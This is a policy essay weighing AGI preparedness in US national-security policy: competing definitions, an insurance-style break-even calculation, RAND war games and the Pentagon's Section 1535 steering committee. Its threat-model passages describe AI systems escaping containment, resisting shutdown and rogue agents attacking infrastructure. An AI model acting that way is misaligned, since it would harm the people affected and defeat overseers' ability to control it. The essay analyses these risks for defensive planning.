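# Preparing for AGI in National-Security Policy: Cheap Insurance or Costly Distortion?

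## What AGI preparedness means and who disputes it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human ability across all or most cognitive work. AGI preparedness means the steps a government takes before such a system arrives so that it can detect, understand and respond to it. In practice that means tracking what the leading laboratories can do, employing people who can test their models, rehearsing crises and writing contingency plans. The debate is mostly American so far. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China called for a state-backed race to AGI, and in December 2025 Congress told the Pentagon to set up a committee whose duties include planning for AGI.

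Supporters treat preparation as insurance, a small expense now against a possible large loss later. Critics reply that organising security policy around AGI also does harm that never shows up in a budget. A fair amount of the disagreement arises because people use "AGI" for different machines and "AGI preparedness" for different policies, so it helps to distinguish these meanings first.

### What would count as AGI

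The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* gives the most demanding definition of AGI in American policy. It describes AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", then adds that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The second condition is stricter, since a system that only matched people in every domain would meet the first but not the second. A system that met the second would be close to what most writers call superintelligence.

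Security planners tend to set the bar lower. Jim Mitre, a vice president at the research organisation RAND, told a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that AGI would have human-level or superhuman intelligence "across a wide variety of cognitive tasks". In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) gave the senators an example with an even lower bar, in which a laboratory announces a model that can do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of human programmers. Such a model would cover only one occupation but would already upset the balance between attack and defence in cyberspace.

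Senator Mike Rounds's bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), uses a definition between these two, covering systems with the "potential to match or exceed" human intelligence across most cognitive tasks. The choice between "every", "most" and "a wide variety" affects which systems count as AGI. A system that proves theorems, writes software and plans supply lines better than nearly anyone, but negotiates poorly, would be AGI under Mitre's definition, arguably under Rounds's, but not under the commission's.

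Congress did not define AGI when it created the Pentagon committee. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), calls for policy on systems that "approach or achieve" AGI, but its definitions clause covers only "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem." The omission may be reasonable, since a committee planning for systems that approach AGI can start work without knowing exactly what counts as AGI.

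Definitions of AGI vary more outside government. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, cites a report that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to count AGI as reached when AI can produce $100 billion in profits. In China the usual term is "general AI". Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for the commission, distinguishes this from the American idea because it means broadly capable systems tailored to industry, which need not rival human minds. Jon Lindsay, a security scholar suspicious of the excitement about AGI, writes in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025) that definitions are "all over the map", ranging from human-level intelligence to a new form of life.

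### The objection that AGI is not a milestone

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *AGI is not a milestone* that better wording would not help. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which made sense as the target of a crash programme (a large, urgent, state-backed effort to build something first) because nobody could doubt whether it had worked and because it had immediate effects on the war. They argue that AGI will have neither property.

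An official could try to judge whether a laboratory has built AGI in three ways, each of which has a problem. She could look at the system's effects, as OpenAI did in 2018 when it defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. But those effects depend on the economy as much as on the model. Whether an AI can outperform a medical researcher, for example, depends partly on whether anyone lets it experiment on patients. She could instead ask whether the model understands and reasons the way people do, but there is no reliable way to look inside and check. The most common approach is to use test scores, but developers can raise those without making the system any more useful.

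Narayanan and Kapoor expect AGI to have no immediate effects. Electricity, computing and the internet each took decades to spread through the economy because firms had to build products, retrain staff and reorganise, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same of AI. They also don't think the first country to reach AGI would keep its lead, since hundreds of thousands of specialists share the relevant knowledge and Chinese companies were, by their 2025 estimate, at most 6 to 12 months behind. In their view, a company's announcement of AGI would therefore give a government nothing to act on. A government running a Manhattan Project for AGI would also be unable to tell when it had finished or how much more to spend.

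They make an exception for AI that speeds up AI research without limit, which might produce sudden effects and for which they want early-warning systems. That is a kind of preparedness, though they would not call it AGI preparedness. They also leave military AI out of the analysis, which is a large gap for the purposes of this report. A new cyber weapon needs only one competent user to change a country's position, whereas a productivity gain must first spread through thousands of firms.

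RAND's planners concede much of the point about thresholds. In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, Mitre and Predd call the threshold unknown and "potentially unknowable", but they plan for AGI anyway, arguing that assuming it won't arrive would leave the country with no ideas if it did. Their RAND colleagues Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) likewise grant in *Infinite Potential* that AGI is hypothetical and that experts disagree about what it is. The milestone objection is therefore much stronger against racing to AGI than against preparing for it, because a race needs a finish line, while a contingency plan needs a list of events that would be bad to meet unprepared. Mitre's million programmers can go on that list whether or not they count as AGI.

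### What AI can do in December 2026

AI has advanced considerably since most of these arguments appeared. In November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (November 2026) describes them in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. When the ARC Prize Foundation (March 2026) launched the reasoning test *ARC-AGI-3*, humans could solve all of its environments and leading models scored under 1 percent. Eight months later Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent, as Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. In April Anthropic had made another model, Claude Mythos Preview, available only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. Epoch AI (June 2026), in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities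 overhyped?*, found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of trend, but a less clear gain in the ability to find them. Reliability is more uneven, though. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (November 2026), in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*, found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59 percent of the questions it could not answer correctly.

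Some of the sceptics' evidence from 2025 is therefore out of date. *The Cost of the AGI Delusion*, by the political scientist Michael Horowitz and the analyst Lauren Kahn (2025), listed weaknesses that it said had persisted in models since 2022: shallow reasoning, brittle generalization, hallucinations, and the lack of long-term memory, metacognition and continual learning. "Shallow reasoning" no longer describes systems that settle problems of this kind, and the ARC scores are strong evidence against "brittle generalization". Hallucination is still a fair complaint about some models. The results above are not evidence either way about continual learning. The AI Now Institute also relayed a stronger claim, that AI cannot create and can only remix what humans have already made. That is hard to reconcile with a proof that human mathematicians had failed to find for more than four decades.

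The more recent claim that scaling has hit diminishing returns (Luong, March 2026) needs at least a qualification. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), the evaluator METR used OpenAI's data on how badly its base models predict unseen text and found that the error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Better algorithms may account for much of this, so Luong could still be right about scale alone, but progress as a whole has not slowed.

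Narayanan and Kapoor's argument has held up better over the year, because it never depended much on what models cannot do. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (November 2026), in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...*, reported growth in output per hour at the low end of its range over the past two years. A year of productivity figures is weak evidence, but slow diffusion would look roughly like this. The Mythos episode fits their view less well. Anthropic did not need a definition of AGI to act, which is consistent with their view, but it acted before the model had spread, because one capability looked dangerous from the start.

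An official could make a decent case that AGI has already arrived under Mitre's wording, but it plainly has not under the commission's.

### Preparing, building first and adopting

Getting ready for AGI can mean any of three policies. A government can prepare for AGI regardless of who builds it, try to build AGI before its rivals do, or concentrate on adoption, which means using existing AI across its armed forces, agencies and economy. People who favour one of these policies often reject another.

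Eric Schmidt (former head of Google), Alexandr Wang (then head of Scale AI) and Dan Hendrycks (Center for AI Safety) want governments to prepare for AGI without racing to build it. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, opposes a government-backed Manhattan Project for AGI and proposes deterrence, transparency and international cooperation instead, according to Fortune (2025).

The commission wants to build AGI first. The specific actions it recommends are long contracts, funding and a top-priority rating for supplies. They do not include testing models for danger or planning for an accident. Nothing suggests that the commissioners would object to such steps, but their recommendation is not a call for preparedness.

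Horowitz and Kahn support AI adoption but oppose a rush to AGI. They would fund AI training for public employees, better data systems and billions of dollars of procurement. Despite the word "delusion" in their title, they write that none of this means officials should stop thinking about AGI.

Preparedness sometimes overlaps with adoption. In a video that RAND posted with his testimony, Mitre gave the government three tasks: understand the state of the technology, look for military uses and let operators experiment with them, and write plans for contingencies such as a loss of control or a Chinese lead. The second task is largely adoption, but it also includes a search for "potential pathways to a wonder weapon", which goes beyond a simple precaution. Whether preparation stays cheap and harmless depends a good deal on how much of this second task it includes.

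### Who is on which side

RAND has the largest organised effort on the planning side. Its *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* has run hundreds of simulations for policymakers and others. In one series, which Smith and colleagues describe, players spent two hours as members of the National Security Council during a simulated attack on the country's networks by rogue AI agents. Some analysts at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, also lean towards planning. *Look Before We Leap on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which CNAS republished from the magazine The Dispatch, grants that no one knows how to define AGI or whether it is possible, but still asks policymakers to take precautions. A CNAS commentary (2025) published four months earlier had started from the same lack of a definition, but complained about a lack of evidence-based deployment and adoption.

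Fewer people favour a crash programme, and most of them are on the commission. Its vice chair, Randall Schriver, and another commissioner, Michael Kuiken, discussed the report with Axios (2025) after its release.

The adoption-first sceptics include Horowitz and Kahn, Narayanan and Kapoor on the economic side, and, since the summer of 2025, Schmidt, who now faults the American focus on AGI. Many of them cite China as a country that focuses on using AI. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) supports their complaint about American priorities and says China is ahead in spreading AI through its society, but it also says China has not de-emphasized AGI.

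Critics such as the AI Now Institute go further and reject the idea of AGI itself. They argue that AGI is a sales pitch that has become "the argument to end all other arguments", and that talk of catastrophe helps the industry as much as talk of utopia does. They rely partly on a survey of nearly five hundred AI researchers, 76 percent of whom thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. That forecast covers only one method, so it does not show that AGI is far off by other routes.

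The last group are safety researchers such as Hendrycks. They take AGI more seriously than the other groups do, want governments to be ready for it, and fear that a race would leave no time to make it safe.

These camps overlap more than it appears from their headlines. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) is part of a series whose editors include Horowitz alongside Mitre and Predd. When Mitre told the Senate that adopting a technology tends to matter more than inventing it, he cited a book by Horowitz.

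They still disagree about three harms that preparation, or its framing, might do beyond the money spent. The first is diversion of attention, staff and funds away from the reliability, testing, oversight and lawful use of the AI that armed forces already field. The second is securitization, the process by which an issue comes to be treated as a threat that justifies exceptional measures. The third is racing, a concern based on the security dilemma, in which one state's steps to protect itself make another feel less safe and respond in kind. A country preparing for a rival's AGI may therefore give the rival a reason to hurry.

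## The case for preparing as insurance

Advocates of AGI preparedness often begin with past surprises. In their *Foreign Affairs* article *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) observe that national-security leaders rarely choose the crises they manage. The September 11 attacks undid George W. Bush's plan to cut back American commitments abroad. The Arab revolutions drew Barack Obama back into the Middle East while he was trying to leave it, and the invasion of Ukraine ended Joe Biden's hope of a stable relationship with Moscow. Officials could see many of the forces behind these events beforehand, but they mostly had no plan for the worst case, so they had to rebuild their strategies in a hurry.

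Chorev and Predd expect AI to bring bigger disruptions, possibly this decade or even during the current presidential term. They say the course of AI is unknowable in detail and, despite their title, don't ask anyone to believe the worst forecast. They want officials to be ready to change their plans, whether those officials are "bullish or bearish" about AI. They also want steps that make the United States more competitive, which is a different aim from insurance.

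The three surprises support the claim that officials can see a trend clearly and still have nothing ready when it turns into an emergency. They cannot show how often planning is worthwhile, because that would also require counting the plans governments made for crises that never came.

Other RAND planners reason similarly. Mitre told the Senate that AGI is plausible and its consequences so profound that the government should plan for it, and Mitre and Predd call AGI a "technically credible possibility". This is an insurance argument without numbers, which holds that nobody can dismiss the chance of a loss that would be hard to absorb.

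### The losses insured against

Mitre and Predd sort the possible losses into five "hard national security problems", which Mitre explained in his testimony.

The most dramatic is the wonder weapon, a decisive military advantage that AGI might suddenly give one country. An example is a system so good at finding and exploiting holes in an enemy's networks that its owner could strike first and leave the victim unable to strike back in cyberspace. Even the prospect of such a weapon could speed up an arms race, and the weapon itself might spread to others.

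Systemic shifts would come more gradually. As armed forces adopt AGI at scale, it could change whether hiding forces is easier than finding them, whether a few precise weapons beat a mass of cheaper ones, and whether commanders should centralise or disperse decisions. The countries that adapt best would gain influence. Preparing for these shifts would look much like adopting AGI. Early spending probably matters least for this problem, because a government would have some time to watch the change and react.

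Mitre's third problem is that an AGI could help nonexperts make dangerous weapons, such as virulent malware, by acting as a "malicious mentor" that takes them through the steps. Mitre concedes that building a weapon of mass destruction requires much more than knowing how, but he adds that AI agents may be able to carry out some of the tasks themselves. A country could suffer harm from such weapons even if it led the world in AI.

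Mitre uses "artificial entities" to mean AI systems with enough autonomy to count as actors in their own right. A system that programs very well might escape from the computers meant to contain it and operate across the internet, with aims its designers never intended. In the extreme case, known as loss of control, it would resist attempts to turn it off.

The last problem, instability, comes from the pursuit of AGI. A government that believes its rival is close to a decisive advantage may arm itself or attack first, even if the belief is false. This loss could occur in a world where AGI turns out to be impossible, so a sceptic who puts the chance of AGI at zero still has reason to worry about how likely other governments think it is.

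These problems need different remedies, and Mitre warned in June 2025 that progress on one could make another worse. A government that rushes to acquire a wonder weapon for fear of being attacked with one adds to instability. If it withholds powerful models from the public to prevent misuse by amateurs, it may also slow the adoption that would help it through a systemic shift.

### Beall's thousand days

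Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who now handles government affairs for The AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, makes a more urgent version of the argument. In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a speech to AI researchers and policymakers, Beall (2025) said the country had perhaps three years, or 1,000 days, to prepare. Counted from the end of May 2025, the 1,000 days end in February 2028, and more than half of them have passed.

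Beall describes two races. In one, the United States is competing with China for economic and military advantage, and he wants it to win. In the other, humanity is racing against its own creation, superintelligence, and he says that race can only be "survived". He uses "AGI" and "superintelligence" almost interchangeably, so his AGI is closer to the commission's very demanding definition than to Mitre's. Like Chorev and Predd, he cites September 11, which he considers a failure of imagination rather than of data.

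His programme has three parts: protect, promote and prepare. Protection includes tighter export controls, plans to deter attacks on data centres and AI researchers, and Manhattan Project-level funding for research into controlling AI. Promotion means faster military adoption of AI and a large build-out of power plants and data centres. Preparation includes classified tests for weaponisation and loss of control, early warning of foreign AGI programmes and of sudden jumps in capability, and a treaty with China. He would also have the government prepare options for nationalising AGI development as a last resort.

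A month later, Beall (2025) gave a milder version to a House committee on competition with China. He said the country "may need a treaty", suggested a narrow dialogue with Beijing on superintelligence, and made any deal conditional on verification. He did not mention nationalisation in his prepared statement.

Much of this would be expensive. Research on the scale of the Manhattan Project and a national programme of power plants would cost far more than a testing office and a set of contingency plans. Beall might still be right to want them, if the danger is as great as he thinks. But the argument that preparation is cheap can apply only to the tests, the warning systems and the diplomacy, and perhaps to planning for nationalisation, but not to carrying it out.

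### Why lead time matters

RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* reports, as a common finding across its research, that a government must develop the tools and plans for a crisis long before it arrives. This is a reason to prepare for AGI now rather than wait until it is closer, even though governments will know much more about it then.

A series of RAND exercises about rogue AI agents provides the best illustration. Smith and colleagues ran the scenario four times in 2025 with 50 players, 17 of them current or former officials. It opens after a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week into the scenario, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading through networks worldwide.

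In the opening round, the players struggled because the right response depended on who had attacked. If it was China, they wanted to move quickly to head off Chinese action elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If it was a rogue AI, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks. They could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation. Most of all, they wanted a way to identify the attacker quickly, which requires people who can analyse an unfamiliar AI model. Many players noted that most such people work for private companies.

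Other gaps were more mundane. The players lacked a good list of which infrastructure to disconnect first, and they didn't know whether the government could shut down one class of robots without shutting down everything. They wanted an existing back channel to Beijing, secure communications and backup systems. A government would struggle to set up any of these in the week between the two rounds.

The players also leaned towards stronger preventive action, even if it was disruptive, when they could not tell whether more attacks were coming. Some of the loss in a crisis may therefore come from the response, and better information could reduce that loss too. Beall has made a related point about regulation. Fox Business's *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race* reports that he blamed a regulatory overcorrection for the country's lack of available nuclear power and argued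 for "smart guardrails today". Presumably legislators are less likely to overcorrect if they write the rules before an accident.

The administration's approach in the summer of 2026 is a small, real example of improvisation. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, describes the administration working with companies on secret safety measures while lawmakers attacked its strategy as "ad-hoc". This does not prove that a plan would have worked better, and the government evidently managed to do something without one.

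There is more direct evidence that expertise is scarce. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, surveyed 111 national-security professionals for *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026). Its announcement of the results, *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, quotes complaints about a "lack of technical expertise among senior officials". In July 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations found that foreign-policy experts agreed on almost nothing except that governments are failing to keep pace (*CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*).

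Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues against leaving the preparation to better AI as a general policy, because people cannot always delegate such challenges to future AI systems. In a loss-of-control crisis, officials would need some way to judge an AI system's advice just when they had reason to distrust AI systems.

Starting early helps some kinds of preparation more than others, though. Trained staff, backup systems and a working channel to Beijing take years to build and stay useful for a while, but written plans become outdated sooner. For example, RAND set its scenario in late 2025 and early 2026 and assumed that technology and world politics would not change much before then. That period has already passed.

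### The arithmetic

Advocates seldom attach figures to the insurance argument, but its structure is simple. Let p be the probability of AGI-scale disruption during the planning period, L the loss if nobody has prepared, and e the share of that loss that preparation would prevent. C is the direct cost of preparing. D is the side cost, a money value for harms such as diversion and securitization. Preparation pays if

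p·e·L > C + D

The left side is the loss that preparation prevents, weighted by the chance that the disruption happens at all. Rearranging gives the break-even probability, above which preparing is worth its cost:

break-even p = (C + D) / (e·L)

For illustration, suppose the government spends $84 million a year for five years (the next section gives the source of that figure), so C is $0.42 billion. Suppose also that AGI-scale disruption would cost $1 trillion, about 3 percent of a year's American output, and that preparation would prevent only 1 percent of that, or $10 billion. The break-even probability is 0.42 divided by 10, or 4.2 percent, if preparation has no side cost, and rises to 24.2 percent if the side cost is $2 billion.

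The result depends heavily on e, as these variations on the same illustrative example show:

| Share of the loss prevented (e) | Break-even p if D = 0 | Break-even p if D = $2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 42% | Never pays |
| 1% | 4.2% | 24.2% |
| 10% | 0.42% | 2.42% |

The formula slightly understates the case for preparing. Homeowners buy fire insurance even though the premium exceeds their average loss, because they can afford the premium but not the loss of a house. A government might likewise prepare when the probability is somewhat below break-even, if the disruption would be hard to recover from.

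It also leaves something out. A fire policy doesn't normally start fires, but preparing for AGI could raise p by encouraging a race. Call the increase Δp. Without preparation the expected loss is p·L, and with it the expected loss is (p + Δp)·(1 − e)·L. The gain from preparing is the difference between them, less the costs:

net gain = p·e·L − Δp·(1 − e)·L − C − D

With p at 10 percent, D at zero and the other illustrative figures unchanged, preparation that has no effect on p saves an expected $1 billion for $0.42 billion, a net gain of $0.58 billion. If preparation raises p from 10 to 10.1 percent, it adds $0.99 billion in expected costs, turning the gain into a loss of about $0.41 billion. The gain disappears once p rises by about 0.06 percentage points, a change far too small for any forecaster to detect.

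If preparation instead lowered p by a tenth of a percentage point, perhaps because a hotline to Beijing prevented a misunderstanding, the net gain would grow to about $1.57 billion. In this example, a barely detectable change in the chance of disruption affects the net gain more than the entire direct cost does.

### The objection from tiny probabilities

A formula that multiplies a probability by a loss can justify almost any expense, at almost any probability, if the loss is large enough. Philosophers call an extreme version of this well-known weakness Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises a reward so large that handing it over seems worthwhile even if the stranger is almost certainly lying.

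Something similar can happen here. If L in the example rises from $1 trillion to $1,000 trillion, which is several times the world's annual output, the $0.42 billion programme breaks even at a probability of about 1 in 24,000. A $100 billion crash programme that prevented the same 1 percent of the loss would break even at 1 percent. Anyone willing to imagine a bad enough catastrophe could defend either programme, along with many projects unrelated to AI.

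The advocates can reply that their p isn't tiny. *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that dozens of respondents to the Institute for Security and Technology's survey put the odds of humans losing control of AI at 10 percent or more. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reported in November 2026 that some experts think superintelligence could arrive as soon as 2027. These are opinions, with no track record of AGI crises to check them against, and loss of control is only one of Mitre and Predd's five problems. Still, 10 percent is well above the 4.2 percent that the small programme needs in the example. The case for a modest testing budget doesn't depend on a fraction-of-a-percent chance of something exotic, as a Pascal's mugging does.

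The objection has more force against expensive programmes, and against attempts to justify them by assuming a larger L. The possible effect of preparation on p limits that justification. When L is enormous, C and D become negligible, and the condition for preparing shrinks to p·e > Δp·(1 − e). L drops out because a bigger catastrophe increases the benefit of preparing and the harm from any added danger in the same proportion. At a p of 10 percent and an e of 1 percent, even free preparation would do net harm if it raised p by slightly more than a tenth of a percentage point.

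L may not always be so large. CNAS (2026) argues that building AGI would not automatically make the United States or China dominant. To gain wealth and power, the winner would still have to apply AGI to valuable tasks at a reasonable cost, and might sometimes fail. This lowers the expected loss from coming second, but does little to reduce the loss from an AI that escapes or an amateur with a dangerous weapon.

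### What nobody has measured

The least supported number in the calculation is e. A budget officer could not take its value from past data, because AGI-scale disruption has not happened and no country has a record of preparing for it well or badly.

RAND's exercises don't fill the gap. The players said which capabilities they wanted but never replayed the same crisis with them, so the exercises can't show whether those capabilities would have helped. People who have just spent two hours failing to stop a rogue AI will naturally ask for better tools. RAND also funded the work partly with gifts from donors such as Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, who fund efforts to reduce catastrophic AI risk, though it says that donors have no influence on its findings. Smith and colleagues sensibly propose giving future players a tool for identifying the attacker, or better-protected infrastructure, to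 see whether it helps. That would test whether preparation improves decisions, though it couldn't put a dollar value on the improvement.

Some advocates of preparing admit that it is hard to work out which policies would help. The AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* makes this concession and adds that some attractive proposals fail when one traces their effects through a scenario. It proposes two early priorities with more confidence: improving the government's awareness of where AI stands and preparing to coordinate with adversaries.

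A bad plan could even make e negative. If the government had prepared only for a Chinese cyberattack and then faced the crisis in RAND's scenario, it might mobilise around Taiwan within days and lose Beijing's cooperation, which it would need to contain the AI.

The claim that preparation is cheap normally refers only to the budget, C, and leaves out the side cost, D. In the example with p at 10 percent and no effect on racing, the programme is worthwhile only if D is below $0.58 billion, about 1.4 times its budget. Nobody has a reliable estimate of D, and the $2 billion used above is an assumption. But a critic who believed that figure could accept the officials' 10 percent and still oppose the programme, because it would break even only at a probability of 24.2 percent.

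### Measures that pay without AGI

The advocates' best answer to this uncertainty is to choose measures that are justified whatever the value of p. A no-regrets measure is worthwhile even if AGI never comes or comes late. Suppose it brings ordinary benefits, B, with or without AGI-scale disruption. It is then worthwhile if B + p·e·L > C + D. If B alone exceeds C + D, this holds even when p is zero, so nobody has to agree on a forecast.

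Protecting power and water systems against hackers is the clearest case of preparation that is useful even without AGI, since hackers already attack them. Government staff who can test AI models also have plenty of work now. *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a Foreign Affairs essay republished by Kritik Bakis, applies the same logic to strategy as a whole. It urges Washington to make choices that would work in several possible futures instead of relying on one prediction.

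RAND has made a similar case for resilience, the ability to absorb damage and keep working. In July 2026 it argued that a country that lost the race to advanced AI could still do better in the long run if it managed the risks well and the early leaders suffered damaging disruptions. Resilience might do little more than protect profit margins in a mild future, but it would matter a great deal in a harsh one. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the AI industry and its supporting systems more resilient as an alternative to an all-out race.

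The phrase "no regrets" can mislead, however. Smith and colleagues' players used it for responses that made sense whoever had launched the attack, such as hardening networks, isolating suspect data centres and planning how to disable dangerous robots. Some of these make sense only once an attack is under way. Isolating a data centre would be an expensive mistake if there were no rogue AI in it. Hardening networks also makes sense beforehand. Studying the psychology of a rogue AI, or writing rules of engagement for fighting one, is much harder to justify if p is close to zero.

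Ordinary benefits are a weaker answer to the critics' complaint about side costs. Suppose the illustrative $0.42 billion programme returned $0.3 billion in everyday improvements to security. The break-even probability would fall from 4.2 to 1.2 percent if there were no side cost, but only from 24.2 to 21.2 percent if the side cost were $2 billion.

If a measure would be worth funding even without AGI, an official could request the money without mentioning AGI. That might lower D, because most of the alleged side effects come from the AGI framing. Advocates could fairly answer that agencies have known about weak infrastructure for years without fixing it, and that the prospect of AGI may finally get them to do so.

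## What the preparations are and what they cost

The preparations the United States has made for AGI are cheap, partly because there are so few. Congress has ordered the Pentagon to set up one committee and funds one small testing centre, and the White House has collected voluntary promises from AI companies. The larger sums in the debate, including the $84 million a year used in the earlier break-even calculations, come from proposals that Congress has not funded.

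### The Pentagon's steering committee

The cheapest measure began as Senator Rounds's July 2025 bill, which called for an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee". When House and Senate negotiators added the committee to the annual defence authorization act that December, they renamed it the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee and mentioned AGI only in its list of duties. Reporters still treated it as an AGI committee, as in DefenseScoop's headline *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence*. The provision became law on December 18, 2025, as Section 1535 of the act.

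The text that AGORA reproduces gives seats to thirteen named officials. The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are co-chairs. The other members are the second-ranking officers of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force, Space Force, and National Guard Bureau; four under secretaries; and the department's chief AI officer. The secretary of defense can add more members.

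The committee has to write policy for AI systems more advanced than any that exist, forecast which technologies could lead to AGI, and judge whether adversaries are pursuing it. It also has to assess how advanced AI would affect commanders, propose ways for humans to override it, estimate the money and people the department will need, and develop defences against an enemy's AI. Much of this would be worth doing even if AGI never came. For example, the armed forces already need override controls for the AI they use. A forecast of whether neuromorphic computing (chips modelled on the brain) might produce AGI is harder to justify except as preparation for AGI.

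Section 1535 provides no budget and no staff. The committee must meet at least every three months and expires on December 31, 2027, so it would meet about seven times at the minimum. This costs almost no money, but the committee's thirteen members also run much of the department, and the time they spend on AGI is taken from their other work.

Congress told the Pentagon to create the committee by April 1, 2026, and there is no clear public sign that it did. That is weak evidence that the Pentagon missed the deadline, because Congress did not ask for an announcement. The first thing the Pentagon must publish is the unclassified part of the committee's report, due by January 31, 2027.

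Staffing at another Pentagon AI office gives some reason to worry, though. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the office, which has overseen the military's responsible use of AI since 2022, had filled just three of its ten authorised positions by February 2026.

The same act covers both AGI and the AI that the Pentagon already uses, at least on paper. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes two provisions on current AI: Section 1533, which orders a team to set standards for testing and buying AI models, and Section 1534, which orders a task force on isolated computing environments for trying them out. LawAI also lists a provision on waivers to the autonomous weapons policy. Lawfare identifies Section 1535 as the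 part about future capabilities.

### War games and contingency plans

War games and written plans cost a little more, though their sponsors rarely publish a price. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 CNAS report by Egan, Michaels and Withers, estimates that a government AI specialist costs about $342,000 a year, including benefits and overheads. At that rate, a team of ten planners would cost roughly $3.4 million a year, excluding travel and computing.

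The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks, has already held two exercises of this kind, in June and September 2024. The first included the FBI, the National Security Agency, Microsoft, OpenAI and Palantir, with observers from four allied countries. CISA used both exercises to write a playbook, released in January 2025, on how companies can voluntarily share information about attacks involving AI. Such attacks do not require AGI, so the exercises were worth holding even if AGI never arrives.

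Plans also need upkeep. Egan and colleagues point out that the National Cyber Incident Response Plan, released in 2016, went eight years without a substantive revision, although the threats had changed a great deal.

Representative Harrigan of North Carolina wants the Pentagon to do this work permanently. Harrigan's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) proposed an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" for the next defence act. Staff would run classified and unclassified war games, write response plans for the crises the games revealed, and look for gaps in the Pentagon's legal authority to carry out those plans. At least half the technical staff would need graduate training in AI or a related field, or equivalent experience, and an exchange programme would send people to AI laboratories for at least 90 days at a time. Both measures would help with the shortage of expertise that RAND's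 players complained about.

The amendment is only a proposal and does not specify a budget. Besides war games, it includes a permanent cell to track Chinese military AI, a classified research programme on countermeasures, and a study of whether the Pentagon should build AGI itself in a secure facility. The war games would be cheap and useful in many futures, but the cost of the countermeasures programme could vary enormously.

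### What the think tanks would add

Egan and colleagues divide preparedness into three capacities. Situational awareness means officials can detect and understand what new AI systems can do. Policy agility means they can change the rules quickly once they know. Incident response means they can contain the damage when something goes wrong. Egan and colleagues make nine recommendations, mostly about coordination, reporting and legal authority.

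Egan and colleagues argue for agility because AI advances faster than the government makes rules. A federal rule typically takes two to three years from proposal to implementation. In the 180 days between President Trump's January 2025 order for an AI plan and the plan's delivery that July, the length of software task that AI models could complete nearly tripled. They therefore want officials to write policy playbooks in advance, setting out which legal powers they could use for each kind of danger and who would have to approve their use.

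This work can reveal problems that cost almost nothing to fix. The Defense Production Act, for example, lets the president demand information from companies when national defence requires it, which would be useful if AI developers stopped sharing test results voluntarily. When the report appeared, the act's main authorities had expired and Congress had not renewed them, a problem that a team writing a playbook would quickly notice.

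The report recommends a board with subpoena power to investigate AI accidents. The proposed board is modeled on the Cyber Safety Review Board, which blamed a 2023 Chinese breach of Microsoft's cloud on avoidable errors by the company. That board completed only three major investigations, partly because its members worked part-time and could not compel companies to cooperate. The Trump administration dismissed them in early 2025. A full-time board would cost more, but it would have ordinary AI accidents to investigate even if AGI never arrived.

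Egan and colleagues base their case on advanced AI and its risks, and rely little on AGI. They also argue that preparation protects innovation, because a disaster could provoke a backlash like the one that held back nuclear power after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. Officials could therefore adopt most of the proposals without framing them around AGI.

The Federation of American Scientists reached a similar list by way of AGI. In September 2025 it gathered about 80 people from government, industry and research at the US Capitol, with funding from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) sets out six policy options that came out of the discussion:

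- definitions of advanced AI based on what it can do, with signposts that show when it is getting close to a dangerous level
- government staff able to test models independently
- war games and contingency plans
- secure channels through which AI companies can report incidents
- a coordination hub modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center
- closer cooperation with allies, especially those that make AI hardware

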